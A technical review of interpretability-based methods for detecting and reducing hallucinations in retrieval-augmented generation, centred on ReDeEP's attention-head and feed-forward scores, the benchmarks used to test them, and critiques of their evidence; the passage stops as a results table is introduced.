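# Detecting and reducing hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation by scoring and rescaling a language model's internal components

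## How a model with the right document can still answer wrongly

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents relevant to a question, and a program adds them to the input of a large language model, which then writes the answer. The documents supply facts that the model could not have learned in training, such as recent events. This reduces made-up answers, but models still write things that the documents contradict or never mention. Some researchers look for the cause inside the network. They try to measure how much each part draws on the documents and how much on memorised knowledge, and then to strengthen or weaken some of those parts.

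Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, give a simple example of a model answering from memory instead of from the passage in its input. They took a real passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout. When given the altered passage and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answers "Germany".

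The test covered many questions, all of which the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. A model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, rarely followed the altered passage more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a model trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. The remaining answers matched neither the original answer nor the altered one and were usually wrong, so a conflict can also cause errors other than repeating the original answer.

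The Taiwan passage is false, and "Germany" is factually correct. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which nobody tampered with the document. A user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. The passage says that 3D ultrasounds are best done between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model tells the user to book between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Both numbers in that wrong sentence come from the passage, so the error can be explained without a competing memory.

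### What counts as a RAG hallucination

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) defines a RAG hallucination as a statement that contradicts the retrieved document or lacks support in it, when the document is accurate and relevant. This excludes errors caused by retrieval, such as a wrong answer that faithfully repeats an outdated page.

A model that answers without any document can also state falsehoods. Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, call statements with no basis in the training data open-domain hallucinations, and statements with no basis in the supplied text closed-domain hallucinations. Open-domain hallucinations are hard to confirm because training sets are huge and often secret. A reader can check for closed-domain hallucinations by comparing each sentence with the supplied text.

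A model can still answer correctly in a knowledge conflict, where the document and the model's memory give different answers. *ReDeEP* opens with two examples in which a correct document contradicts the model's memory. The model follows the document and answers correctly in one, but hallucinates in the other. The ultrasound answer is a hallucination with no visible conflict. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, give a fuller list of cases. The needed fact may be only in the document, only in memory, in both (where the two may agree or conflict), or in neither.

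A claim counts as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. If a model summarizes an article and adds a local official's correct name that the article never gives, Niu and colleagues count the name as a hallucination. Such possibly true additions make up 13.5% of all the hallucinated passages they marked, and 29% of those in question answering. Unsupported additions are much more common in their data than outright contradictions. In a typical case, the data lists takeout for a restaurant and the model writes "takeout and delivery".

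It is unclear how many of these errors come from memory. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) classifies 3,540 hallucinated spans that were added when the same data was relabelled. It attributes only 8% to interference from prior knowledge, compared with 39% to unsupported generalisation and 25% to slips of number or logic. The original annotators had missed these spans, which are probably the subtler ones, and the classification relies on reading the text, which cannot show where in the network a phrase came from. Still, a method that treats every hallucination as memory overriding the document makes an assumption that the labels do not establish.

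### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this updated vector the residual stream.

An attention head is the unit that moves information between tokens, and it is the only kind of part that does. Llama-2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023 and that much of this research uses, has 1,024 of them. For the current token *i*, a head compares that token's vector with the vector of every token up to that point and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. The weights settle where the head attends. A fixed matrix then settles what it carries over:

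$$\text{Attn}_i^{l,h}=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}^{l,h}\,x_j^{l-1}\,W_{OV}^{l,h}$$

Here *l* and *h* number the layer and the head, *a* is the weight on token *j*, *x* is that token's vector as it leaves the layer below, and *W* with the subscript OV is the matrix. In some heads, called copying heads, this matrix makes the model more likely to write the token the head attends to, so attending to "Taiwan" pushes the answer towards "Taiwan". Elhage and colleagues proposed a test for copying heads in 2021. It multiplies the head's matrix with the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores, then counts the positive eigenvalues of the product. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some mix of tokens raises the scores of that same mix.

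After the heads, each layer has a feed-forward network (FFN), which transforms one token's vector without consulting the others:

$$\text{FFN}^l(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

Each *k* is a learned "key" vector, and each *v* is the "value" vector paired with it. The better the incoming vector matches a key, the more of that key's value the network adds to the stream. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed reading this as a store of memories, in which each key detects a pattern and its value holds what the model learned to associate with that pattern. On that reading, a vector representing something like "American enemy, 1917" would match keys whose values make "Germany" a more likely output.

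The picture is useful but incomplete. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Parameters to Answers* that such work ties knowledge to the model's weights without explaining how a question reaches the right entry. RAG adds a second difficulty, because attention heads have usually mixed material from the document into a vector before it enters a feed-forward layer. What the layer adds therefore depends on both the document and the model's memory.

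Because every part only adds to the stream, the final vector of the last token is a plain sum:

$$x^{L}=x^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{Attn}^{l,h}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{FFN}^{l}$$

The first term is the token's starting vector, *L* is the number of layers and *H* is the number of heads in each layer. To choose the next token, the model normalises this final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because multiplication distributes over a sum, each head and feed-forward layer makes a separate contribution to the scores of "Germany" and "Taiwan" once the scale of the normalisation is fixed, so each component can be scored individually.

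It also lets a researcher rescale one term while the model runs, multiplying it by 2 or 0.5, or by zero to remove it, without changing the trained weights. The terms are not independent, because each layer's input is the stream that earlier layers have added to. Doubling one head's output in layer 10 therefore changes the output of every later layer, and the net effect on the answer can differ from the effect of doubling that head's term alone.

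The logit lens is a way of reading the stream before it is finished. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It takes the vector after some middle layer and puts it through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^l)=\text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U$$

The result shows which next token the intermediate vector makes most likely. With the Taiwan passage in the input, "Taiwan" could be the top prediction up to a certain layer and "Germany" the top prediction after it. Comparing readings from just before and after a feed-forward layer shows how much that layer shifted the prediction, and *ReDeEP* bases its measure of memory use on this difference. The lens is an approximation because training fits the unembedding matrix only to final vectors.

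### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from a few datasets of questions, documents and answers, including RAGTruth, HalluRAG, Dolly (AC) and NQ-Swap. AC stands for "accurate context", and NQ-Swap applies the substitution method of Longpre and colleagues to Natural Questions.

| Set | Material | Size | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Everyday questions with web passages; business overviews from Yelp data; news summaries | 2,965 inputs, 17,790 answers from six models | Two people per answer, marking the exact words |
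| Dolly (AC) | Summaries, questions on a text, information extraction | Roughly 40 to 60 hallucinated answers per model | Three annotators, judging whole answers |
| HalluRAG | Questions on Wikipedia facts newer than February 2024, with and without the needed passage | 19,731 sentences from three models | GPT-4o, compared with people on 274 sentences |
| NQ-Swap | Google questions, with the answer in the passage replaced by another name, date or number | About 4,000 questions | The substitution itself |

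According to *CORTEX* (2026), RAGTruth is the only public RAG benchmark with human labels fine enough to test detection token by token. Its two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers but on only 78.8% of the marked spans, and a third person reviewed the cases where they differed considerably. Labeling hallucinations is hard even for trained people. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that annotators trained for a newer benchmark were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate where two of them agreed.

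Researchers have since found many errors in RAGTruth. The revised labelling mentioned above differs from the original in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original had marked no hallucination. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, had GPT-5 sort 50 false alarms and 50 misses from their detector. GPT-5 attributed 32% of the false alarms and 16% of the misses to wrong labels. It attributed another 24% of the false alarms to documents too vague or irrelevant to answer the question, which breaks the premise that the document is good. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and the sorting was automatic.

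A labeling convention also inflates the counts. An empty field in the Yelp data means "unknown", but models often write "no" instead, and Niu and colleagues label that a hallucination. Such cases account for 11.5% of all marked spans and for 209 of GPT-4's 354 spans in the Yelp task.

Sun and colleagues built Dolly (AC) from material in *RefChecker* (2024), a benchmark with three settings that differ in the context a model receives, and had the missing labels added. They don't report the dataset's size, but their recall figures are consistent with 57 or 58 hallucinated answers for Llama-2-7B and 41 for Llama-3-8B, so one answer changes recall by about two percentage points.

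The facts in HalluRAG postdate the models' training, so the models should not have memorised the answers. This makes hallucinations easy to define, but the dataset can't be used to study cases where a model's memory of a particular fact overrides the document. Ridder and Schilling acknowledge that the dataset is small and that its questions are worded like the passages. Classifiers they trained on HalluRAG did little better than chance on RAGTruth (50 to 57% correct for the two 7-billion-parameter models), and classifiers trained on RAGTruth were 50 to 64% correct on HalluRAG.

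Yeh and colleagues use only HalluRAG's answerable questions. Their published figures are consistent with a test set of 79 answers per model, of which 20 are hallucinated for Llama-2-7B, 12 for Llama-2-13B and 10 for Mistral-7B. Ridder and colleagues have since built a successor to HalluRAG, RAGognize, with 18,492 answers and labels for every token. An AI model again supplied the labels, and one person checked 100 of them.

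NQ-Swap can be built without annotators. *AdaCAD* (2024) and *CoCoA* (2025) both describe the version now in use as 4,000 questions whose answers are named entities. Longpre and colleagues had people grade 80 to 100 examples of each kind of substitution. When the replacement was of the same type and came from the same dataset, 84% of passages read fluently, compared with 98% of the original passages, and graders found the intended answer in 82%, compared with 91%. A bigger reservation is that the altered documents are false, so NQ-Swap measures whether a model follows a passage that contradicts its memory. This is a knowledge conflict, not a RAG hallucination in the strict sense.

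### How researchers grade a detector

A detector gives each answer a score, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be hallucinated. Suppose three hallucinated answers get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two faithful ones get 0.6 and 0.1.

The AUC is the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random faithful one, and guessing gives 0.5. The detector orders five of the six such pairs here correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow the labels (1 for hallucinated, 0 for faithful) along a straight line, on a scale from -1 to 1. It is 0.60 for these five answers.

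The other measures need a threshold. If the detector flags everything above 0.7, it flags two answers, both of which are hallucinated. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, is 1. Recall, the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, is two thirds. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduces precision to 0.75 but raises recall to 1 and F1 to 0.86, although the detector is the same.

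An F1 score can overstate how well a detector works. Half of the Llama-2-7B answers in the RAGTruth test set are hallucinated, so a rule that flags every answer gets an F1 of 0.67.

AUC can also be misleading when researchers pool different tasks. In RAGTruth, 69% of the business overviews contain a hallucination, compared with 29% of the other answers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that a detector may pick up features of the task instead of hallucination. Based on the counts that Niu and colleagues published, a detector that gives every business overview a 1 and everything else a 0, without using the answer's text, would reach an AUC of 0.68 over all six models. It would reach 0.77 for Llama-2-13B, which hallucinated in 983 of its 1,033 overviews.

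### Which models the research covers

Methods of this kind require access to attention weights and the vectors passed between layers, and rescaling also requires changing them while the model runs. Companies do not give that access when they offer a model only through an online interface, as OpenAI does with GPT-4. The published work therefore uses open models, nearly all of them small. Sun and colleagues studied Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Llama-3 with 8 billion, and Yeh and colleagues added Mistral-7B.

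Newer studies test different models, but mostly of similar size. *RAGognizer* reports its best results with Qwen3-4B. *LEMON* (October 2026) extends RAGTruth to Mistral-Nemo-12B and two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only to label their answers. The main exception is Llama-4-Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters at a time. Yeh and colleagues ran it as a proxy, a second model that reads another model's answer and provides internal signals for judging that answer. A proxy can help judge GPT-4's answers, but it cannot show what happened inside GPT-4.

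It is hard to guess how the findings would carry over to larger systems. GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 of its 989 RAGTruth question-answering responses and Llama-2-7B in 510, so the errors that remain in a stronger model may be different in kind. Greater size alone does not stop a model from relying on memory, at least in older models. When Longpre and colleagues trained four versions of one model, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the larger ones stuck to the memorised answer more often.

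## Scoring document use and memory use, and comparing the scores with human labels

To test whether hallucinated answers draw less on the document and more on memory, Sun and colleagues proposed two scores. The External Context Score (ECS) measures how closely the generated text matches the part of the document that an attention head attends to. The Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the predicted next token. The researchers computed both scores for answers that people had already labelled, and looked for differences between the faithful and hallucinated ones.

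The pairing assumes that attention heads bring in information from the document and feed-forward layers supply memorised facts. This is a simplification, because *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes heads in Llama-3.1-8B that also encode memorised relations.

### The External Context Score

The program computes ECS for one head and one generated token at a time. It ranks the document's tokens by the attention the head gives them, keeps the top 10%, and averages their last-layer vectors. ECS is the cosine between that average and the generated token's last-layer vector. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

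$$e=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j\in I}x_j^{L},\qquad \text{ECS}_n^{l,h}=\frac{e\cdot x_n^{L}}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert x_n^{L}\rVert}$$

Here *I* is the set of tokens that head *h* in layer *l* attends to most, and *n* is the generated token.

Suppose a document has 20 tokens, so the program keeps two, with last-layer vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.8, 0.4), which has length 0.894. If the generated token's vector is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the dot product is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.8. Dividing by 0.894 gives an ECS of 0.894. A generated token with the vector (0.8, −0.6) would get 0.447. The average scores that Sun and colleagues plot for Llama-2-7B are lower, between 0.16 and 0.28.

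A head's ECS for a whole answer is its average over the answer's tokens. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each of its answers has 1,024 ECS values.

The formula uses attention only to choose tokens. A head that puts 1% of its attention on the document gets the same score as one that puts 90% there, if both rank the same tokens highest. The cosine compares last-layer vectors, which are computed long after most heads have acted and are the same for every head. The model also predicts the next token from the last-layer vector at each position, so ECS partly compares what comes next in the document with what the model is about to write.

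ECS can be low either because the head attends to the wrong passage or because it attends to the right one but the model writes something else. The paper presents ECS as covering both, but in their conference slides Sun and colleagues tie it only to whether the model keeps and uses what the heads found. The formula cannot distinguish these causes. It can also give a high score to a model that attends to an irrelevant passage and copies it faithfully.

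Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) object in *FACTUM* that ECS draws on the whole prompt, including the instructions and the first token, which often receives a large share of attention regardless of the text. The published formula covers only the document's tokens, so this objection would apply to how people run the method, not to its definition.

### The Parametric Knowledge Score

PKS uses the logit lens twice, just before a feed-forward layer and just after it. Each reading gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far each one lies from their average:

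$$\text{PKS}_n^{l}=\frac12\sum_v p_v\ln\frac{p_v}{m_v}+\frac12\sum_v q_v\ln\frac{q_v}{m_v},\qquad m_v=\frac{p_v+q_v}{2}$$

In this formula *p* is the distribution before the layer, *q* is the distribution after it, and *v* runs over the vocabulary.

If a vocabulary contains only "Taiwan", "Germany" and "France", their probabilities might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before the layer and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 after it. The averages are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The first sum is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), which is 0.309 − 0.162 + 0 = 0.147. The second sum has the same value, so the PKS is 0.147 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A layer that leaves the probabilities unchanged scores 0, and the highest possible score is ln 2, or about 0.693.

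PKS measures how much a layer changes the prediction, but not the direction of the change. A layer that moved the prediction from "Germany" to "Taiwan", towards the document, would also get 0.147, as would a layer that made an equally large change that fixed the grammar. Sun and colleagues themselves call the two scores intuitive proxies that may not be exact. Yeh and colleagues object that nobody had checked whether the scores track the use of document and memory.

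The published PKS values for Llama-2-7B are only about two or three millionths. Averaging the terms over the model's 32,000 vocabulary tokens instead of summing them would give values of about that size, though the paper doesn't mention averaging. Dividing every score by the same constant doesn't change which answers score higher.

### How the method ranks copying heads

Sun and colleagues also wanted to know whether the heads most closely tied to hallucination are copying heads. Elhage and colleagues identify copying heads by checking a matrix for positive eigenvalues. The matrix has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is how much attending to token *i* raises the score of token *j*.

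Sun and colleagues estimate the share of positive eigenvalues from two quantities that are easier to compute, because they consider computing the eigenvalues themselves too demanding. One is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the boost that a token gives to itself, so a head that copies most tokens has a large positive trace. The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so its sign is an imperfect indication of whether most of them are positive. For example, eigenvalues of 5, −1, −1 and −1 add up to 2, although only one of the four is positive.

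The other quantity comes from the Gershgorin circle theorem, which locates eigenvalues without computing them. Each eigenvalue lies in at least one disc centred on a diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. For a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0.5, 2), the discs run from 2 to 4 and from 1.5 to 2.5, so both eigenvalues must be positive. The method collects the end points of all the discs and counts the outliers, which lie more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the values. With 32,000 columns, each radius is the sum of 31,999 absolute values, so most discs are probably wide enough to include both positive and negative numbers.

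The method then ranks heads by fewest outliers and, as written, by largest absolute trace, and adds the two ranks to get the copying-head score. Using the absolute value ranks a head with a trace of −400 above one with a trace of 300, although a strongly negative trace suggests that the head makes the tokens it attends to less likely. This may be an error in the write-up, but if the calculation does work this way, the list of copying heads could include some that do the opposite of copying.

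The shortcut may also be unnecessary. An attention head in Llama-2-7B passes everything through a vector of 128 numbers, so its large matrix has at most 128 nonzero eigenvalues. A 128-by-128 matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and computing them exactly from that smaller matrix is quick.

### Differences between faithful and hallucinated answers

Sun and colleagues ran the comparison on Llama-2-7B and the training part of RAGTruth, which holds about 2,500 of that model's answers. In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the average ECS was higher for faithful answers than for hallucinated ones. They also correlated each head's ECS with the human labels across answers. In most heads, a higher ECS went with a lower chance of hallucination.

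Across the heads, the copying-head score had a correlation of 0.41 with the ECS difference and 0.46 with the strength of the link between ECS and the label. Copying heads therefore tend to show both results more strongly than other heads.

For feed-forward layers, PKS was higher in hallucinated answers, mainly in the later layers, where it correlated positively with the hallucination label. Sun and colleagues call the later layers with strong correlations "Knowledge FFNs" because they think these layers cause hallucinations by adding too much memorised knowledge. Dassen and colleagues, however, found that when models cited sources in long reports, the feed-forward layers changed the residual stream more if the citation was correct. They measured the length of the vector that each layer adds, which is a different quantity from PKS, but their result makes it harder to treat strong feed-forward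 activity as a general sign of error.

The ECS result is weak evidence about copying heads in particular, because 98% of heads show a difference and only a small group of them copies. A correlation of 0.41 between the copying-head score and the ECS difference accounts for about 17% of the variation between heads, and a correlation of 0.46 accounts for about 21%. The 1,006 heads are also not separate confirmations, since they all share the same generated-token vectors and differ only in which tenth of the document they select. If the vectors in hallucinated answers are generally further from the document's vectors, almost every head will show a lower ECS, wherever it attends.

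Sun and colleagues don't report a simple control, which is to compute ECS with a random tenth of the document's tokens. If the gap between faithful and hallucinated answers remained, attention would explain little of it. Their two correlations also don't compare heads within the same layer, so they don't separate copying from a head's position in the network. Copying heads may be more common in certain layers, where ECS differences may be larger for another reason. Their later experiment with disrupted attention does compare heads within the same layer.

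Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) reproduced part of the pattern in *InterpDetect*, using questions about company financial reports and Qwen3-0.6b, a small model with 448 heads. Every head had a higher average ECS for faithful answers, and PKS was again higher for hallucinated answers in the later layers, except the last one. But they found no correlation with copying-head scores, so they used all the heads in their detector. They used a different copying score, based on eigenvalues, so either the model or the measure could explain the mismatch.

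Their version of ECS also relies less on attention. For each sentence of an answer, the program finds the document passage that a head attends to most, and a separate text-embedding model then measures how similar the sentence is to that passage. The head affects the score only by picking the passage, so it is less surprising that the scores from all 448 heads agree.

### Whether the model reads the right passage and then loses it

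To find out why ECS is low in hallucinated answers, Sun and colleagues took RAGTruth cases in which Llama-2-7B had hallucinated and cut each document into short passages. For each hallucinated span, they averaged the attention weights from when the model was writing it and picked the passage with the most attention. They gave GPT-4o this passage, the document, the answer and the annotators' explanation of the error, and asked whether the passage could serve as evidence of a conflict in the answer. GPT-4o answered yes in 77.5% of cases.

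In the ultrasound example, a yes would mean that the heads had attended to the sentence that gives 24 to 30 weeks as the best time for pictures while the model was generating "20 and 32 weeks". Sun and colleagues conclude that the model usually attends to the right passage but loses the information before it generates a word. They suggest that copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of tokens they attend to, may be responsible. They therefore argue for strengthening the output of copying heads instead of redirecting attention.

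The final version of the paper adds a second check, using questions that Llama-2-7B got wrong but another model in RAGTruth answered faithfully. It leaves out cases with above-average PKS to limit the influence of the feed-forward layers. In 65.2% of the remaining cases, GPT-4o judged that the most-attended passage contained relevant information from the faithful answer.

Neither figure has a baseline. RAGTruth documents are short, often a few hundred words on a single subject, so a passage picked at random could easily contain something relevant. If GPT-4o would accept 60% of random passages, 77.5% would be weak evidence that the model had found the right one. There is also no matching figure for faithful answers. If the most-attended passage were relevant in 78% of those, the failure would indeed lie after the reading step, but if it were relevant in 95%, poor attention would explain a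 good part of the hallucinations.

The check averages attention across the model, so the copying heads may have attended to something else. It also doesn't fit errors in which the model adds a detail that the document never mentions, because no passage contains the correct version. Niu and colleagues found such additions to be much more common than contradictions. In an earlier version of their paper, Sun and colleagues described the 77.5% as attention to "the correct information", but the final version describes it as attention to information that supports the conflict, which is closer to the question GPT-4o had to answer.

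### Questions the model can answer from memory

PKS is meant to measure the use of memory, so Sun and colleagues tested how the scores behave when the model already knows the answer. They took the questions that Llama-2-7B had answered faithfully with a document and asked them again without it. GPT-4o compared the new answers with the faithful ones, and the researchers counted a match as a question the model could answer from memory. For these questions, the original answers written with the document had a higher ECS and a lower PKS than hallucinated answers.

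Sun and colleagues take this as support for their account, in which models use the document well when they know the answer and add too much from memory when they hallucinate. The result is slightly odd for a measure of memory use, because the feed-forward layers score lower on questions whose answers are demonstrably in the model's memory. One explanation is that memory and document agree in these cases, so later layers have little left to change. If so, PKS would track disagreement or uncertainty more than the amount of memory in use.

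The comparison also mixes the effects of faithfulness and knowledge, because one group contains faithful answers to known questions, while the other contains hallucinated answers to questions that may be known or unknown. Faithful answers already had a higher ECS and a lower PKS in the main analysis, so any large sample of them would probably give the same result. Isolating the effect of knowledge would require comparing faithful answers to known questions with faithful answers to unknown ones, and doing the same for hallucinated answers. The paper doesn't include those comparisons.

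The groups probably contain different tasks too. Llama-2-7B may be able to explain from memory how to prepare for an ultrasound, but it can't describe a particular restaurant in Santa Barbara or summarize a news story without the text. The known group therefore probably consists mostly of everyday questions. Almost half of the model's hallucinated answers in RAGTruth (888 of 1,832) are business overviews.

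### What else the correlations could reflect

The mix of tasks could distort the main comparison in the same way, because Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its business overviews, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its news summaries.

Suppose a head's ECS were 0.20 for every business overview and 0.30 for every other answer, faithful or not. Niu and colleagues counted 1,832 hallucinated answers from Llama-2-7B, 888 of them overviews, and 1,133 faithful answers, 145 of them overviews. The average ECS would then be 0.25 for hallucinated answers and 0.29 for faithful ones. The head would appear to detect hallucinations, even though its score contains no information about them within any one task.

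Such a difference is plausible because the source for an overview is structured data, full of field names, brackets and true-or-false values, which the model has to turn into prose. The generated tokens may be unlike those in the data even when every statement is correct. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* reports that a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish this task from the others using only Llama-2-7B's activations at the final token in the last layer, the same layer from which ECS takes the vectors it compares.

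The same paper measured how well ReDeEP's combined score, which weighs PKS against ECS, correlates with the labels inside each task:

| Model | All tasks together | Business overviews | Question answering | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Most of the pooled correlation seems to come from the task. For Llama-2-7B, flagging every business overview gives a correlation of 0.45, higher than ReDeEP's 0.40. Within tasks, the association holds up best in question answering, where it is weak but positive for all three models. The test set has 150 answers per task, so chance alone can easily move the within-task figures by 0.08 in either direction. The ReDeEP figures are for the combined score, and Sun and colleagues do not report results for individual heads within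 each task, so some heads could do better.

Answer length may also matter, because RAGTruth counts an answer as hallucinated if any part of it is, which gives longer answers more chances to be counted. If each sentence had a 10% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, 41% of five-sentence answers and 65% of ten-sentence answers would count as hallucinated. Niu and colleagues found more hallucinations in longer answers. In summaries and answers to questions, they also found that hallucinations were concentrated towards the end. If ECS or PKS changes as an answer goes on, for example because models tend to finish with general remarks, the averages would correlate with the label for that reason alone.

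The length of the document affects ECS more directly. The score averages the top 10% of tokens, so it uses 30 tokens in a 300-token article and 100 in a 1,000-token one. The larger average is less specific to any one passage. In RAGTruth's news summaries, the average number of hallucinated spans rises from 0.29 for the shortest third of articles to 0.44 for the longest third. In the other two tasks, the average barely changes with the length of the source.

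Wording is harder to rule out, because ECS rises with similarity to the document. A faithful paraphrase may score lower than a direct quotation, and the wrong sentence about ultrasounds could score well because it takes its numbers and the phrase "best pictures" from the passage. This might also explain why copying heads show larger differences. A head that attends to the words the model is about to repeat will have a higher ECS when the answer quotes the document than when it doesn't. The score would then partly measure quotation, which often but not always accompanies accuracy.

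Tan and colleagues' results help with some of these problems. All their questions concern financial reports, so a mix of tasks such as restaurant overviews and news summaries can't explain the differences they found. But their labels are weaker because they came from an automatic hallucination detector. Tan and colleagues kept an answer only if at least one of two language models agreed with the detector, which left 1,852 of 3,000 answers. Dropping the disputed cases probably makes hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers look easier to separate than they are.

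Wording remains a problem there too. Many of the questions ask for a calculation, such as the growth rate of a division's operating income. The result may not appear in the report, and calculations are also prone to mistakes. Sentences with calculations could therefore have both a lower ECS and more hallucinations than sentences that repeat a figure from the report.

RAGTruth allows a stricter comparison because its annotators marked the exact words that were hallucinated. Comparing those words with the rest of the same answer would keep the task, document and answer length the same. The comparison would still need to match words by type and position, since names and numbers are more likely to be wrong than "the" or "and".

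## Combining the two scores into a detector

ECS and PKS could help flag bad answers even if they only loosely measure how much the model uses the document and its own memory. Sun and colleagues combined them in a detector called ReDeEP, which adds up PKS over selected feed-forward layers and subtracts ECS over selected attention heads. A token gets a high score if the layers changed the prediction a lot and the text is unlike the parts of the document that the heads attended to.

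$$H_n=\alpha\sum_{l\in F}\text{PKS}_n^{l}-\beta\sum_{(l,h)\in A}\text{ECS}_n^{l,h}$$

Here *F* is the set of selected layers, *A* is the set of selected heads, and α and β are positive weights. Suppose two layers have PKS values of 0.5 and 0.7, two heads have ECS values of 0.8 and 0.4, α is 1 and β is 0.6. Then the token's score is 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.48. An answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores, and the detector flags the answer if its score exceeds a threshold. Because each token has its own score, the detector can also run while the model is still writing, as it does in the rescaling method AARF.

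Averaging scores across all the tokens in an answer makes short errors hard to detect. In RAGTruth, an answer counts as hallucinated even if only one number is wrong. In a 200-token answer where five wrong tokens score 0.8 and the rest score 0.2, the average is 0.215, barely above the 0.2 of an answer with no errors. Using the highest-scoring stretch of text instead would make such errors easier to detect, but would also make the detector more sensitive to noise.

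### The argument for using both scores

Sun and colleagues justify combining the two scores with an argument about confounding. A confounder is a factor that affects both a measurement and the outcome, and so distorts the apparent link between them. Hot weather, for example, increases both ice cream sales and drownings, so the two rise together although neither causes the other.

Sun and colleagues argue that detectors based on a model's internal vectors cannot cleanly isolate memorised knowledge, because those vectors already contain material from the document. A feed-forward layer might change the prediction a lot because the document prompted it to, and a detector using PKS alone would treat that change as a sign of hallucination. Memorised knowledge also shapes the answer, so comparing the answer with the document does not isolate the document's influence. Methods based on the model's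 uncertainty mix both influences in one number. They therefore use PKS and ECS as two variables in a regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other fixed.

This works only to the extent that the scores measure what they are supposed to. If ECS is a poor measure of document use, including it leaves much of the document's influence uncontrolled. The regression also omits task type, which strongly affects how often models hallucinate in RAGTruth. Adding a second informative score usually improves a detector even without confounding, so better results from the combination don't by themselves support the argument.

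### Comparing chunks instead of tokens

The token version computes an ECS for every selected head at every generated token. Sun and colleagues also built a faster version that splits the document and the answer into chunks of at most 256 characters, with an overlap of 20.

For each selected head and each chunk of the answer, the program averages the attention weights going to each chunk of the document and picks the document chunk with the highest average. A separate text-embedding model, BGE, then turns the two chunks into vectors, and ECS is the cosine between them:

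$$\text{ECS}^{l,h}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\cos\big(\text{emb}(r_j),\,\text{emb}(c_j^{l,h})\big)$$

In this formula, *M* is the number of chunks in the answer, *r* is an answer chunk, and *c* is the document chunk that the head attends to most. PKS stays almost the same, except that the program averages it over the tokens in each chunk and then over the chunks.

As in Tan and colleagues' version of ECS, a head's score depends only on which chunks it picks, so two heads that pick the same chunks get the same score. With a document of only five or six chunks, many heads will probably pick the same ones, so the score may depend more on BGE than on the choice of heads.

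### Putting the scores on the same scale

The two scores differ so much in size that they can't simply be added. The published PKS values for Llama-2-7B are a few millionths, while the ECS values are around 0.2. The differences in PKS between faithful and hallucinated answers are smaller still, and Sun and colleagues multiplied them by ten million to plot them.

For Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, the token version uses ten layers, one head and a β of 0.2. Ten PKS values of three millionths each add up to 0.00003, while an ECS of 0.2, multiplied by β, subtracts 0.04. Nearly every answer would get a negative score, yet the published threshold is 0.6. The program must therefore rescale the scores at some point, but the paper doesn't describe how. A common method would be to rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 over a set of answers.

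Anyone reusing the method needs the missing step, because the published weights only make sense together with the scaling. If the scaling range comes from the answers under test, an answer's score also depends on the other answers in the batch. A detector for live use would need a range fixed in advance.

### Results on the benchmarks

Sun and colleagues compared ReDeEP with up to 17 other methods. For each model, the table gives the AUC of both versions of ReDeEP and of the strongest competing method. The Llama-3-8B results come from an earlier version of the paper because the conference version omits that model from its main comparison.

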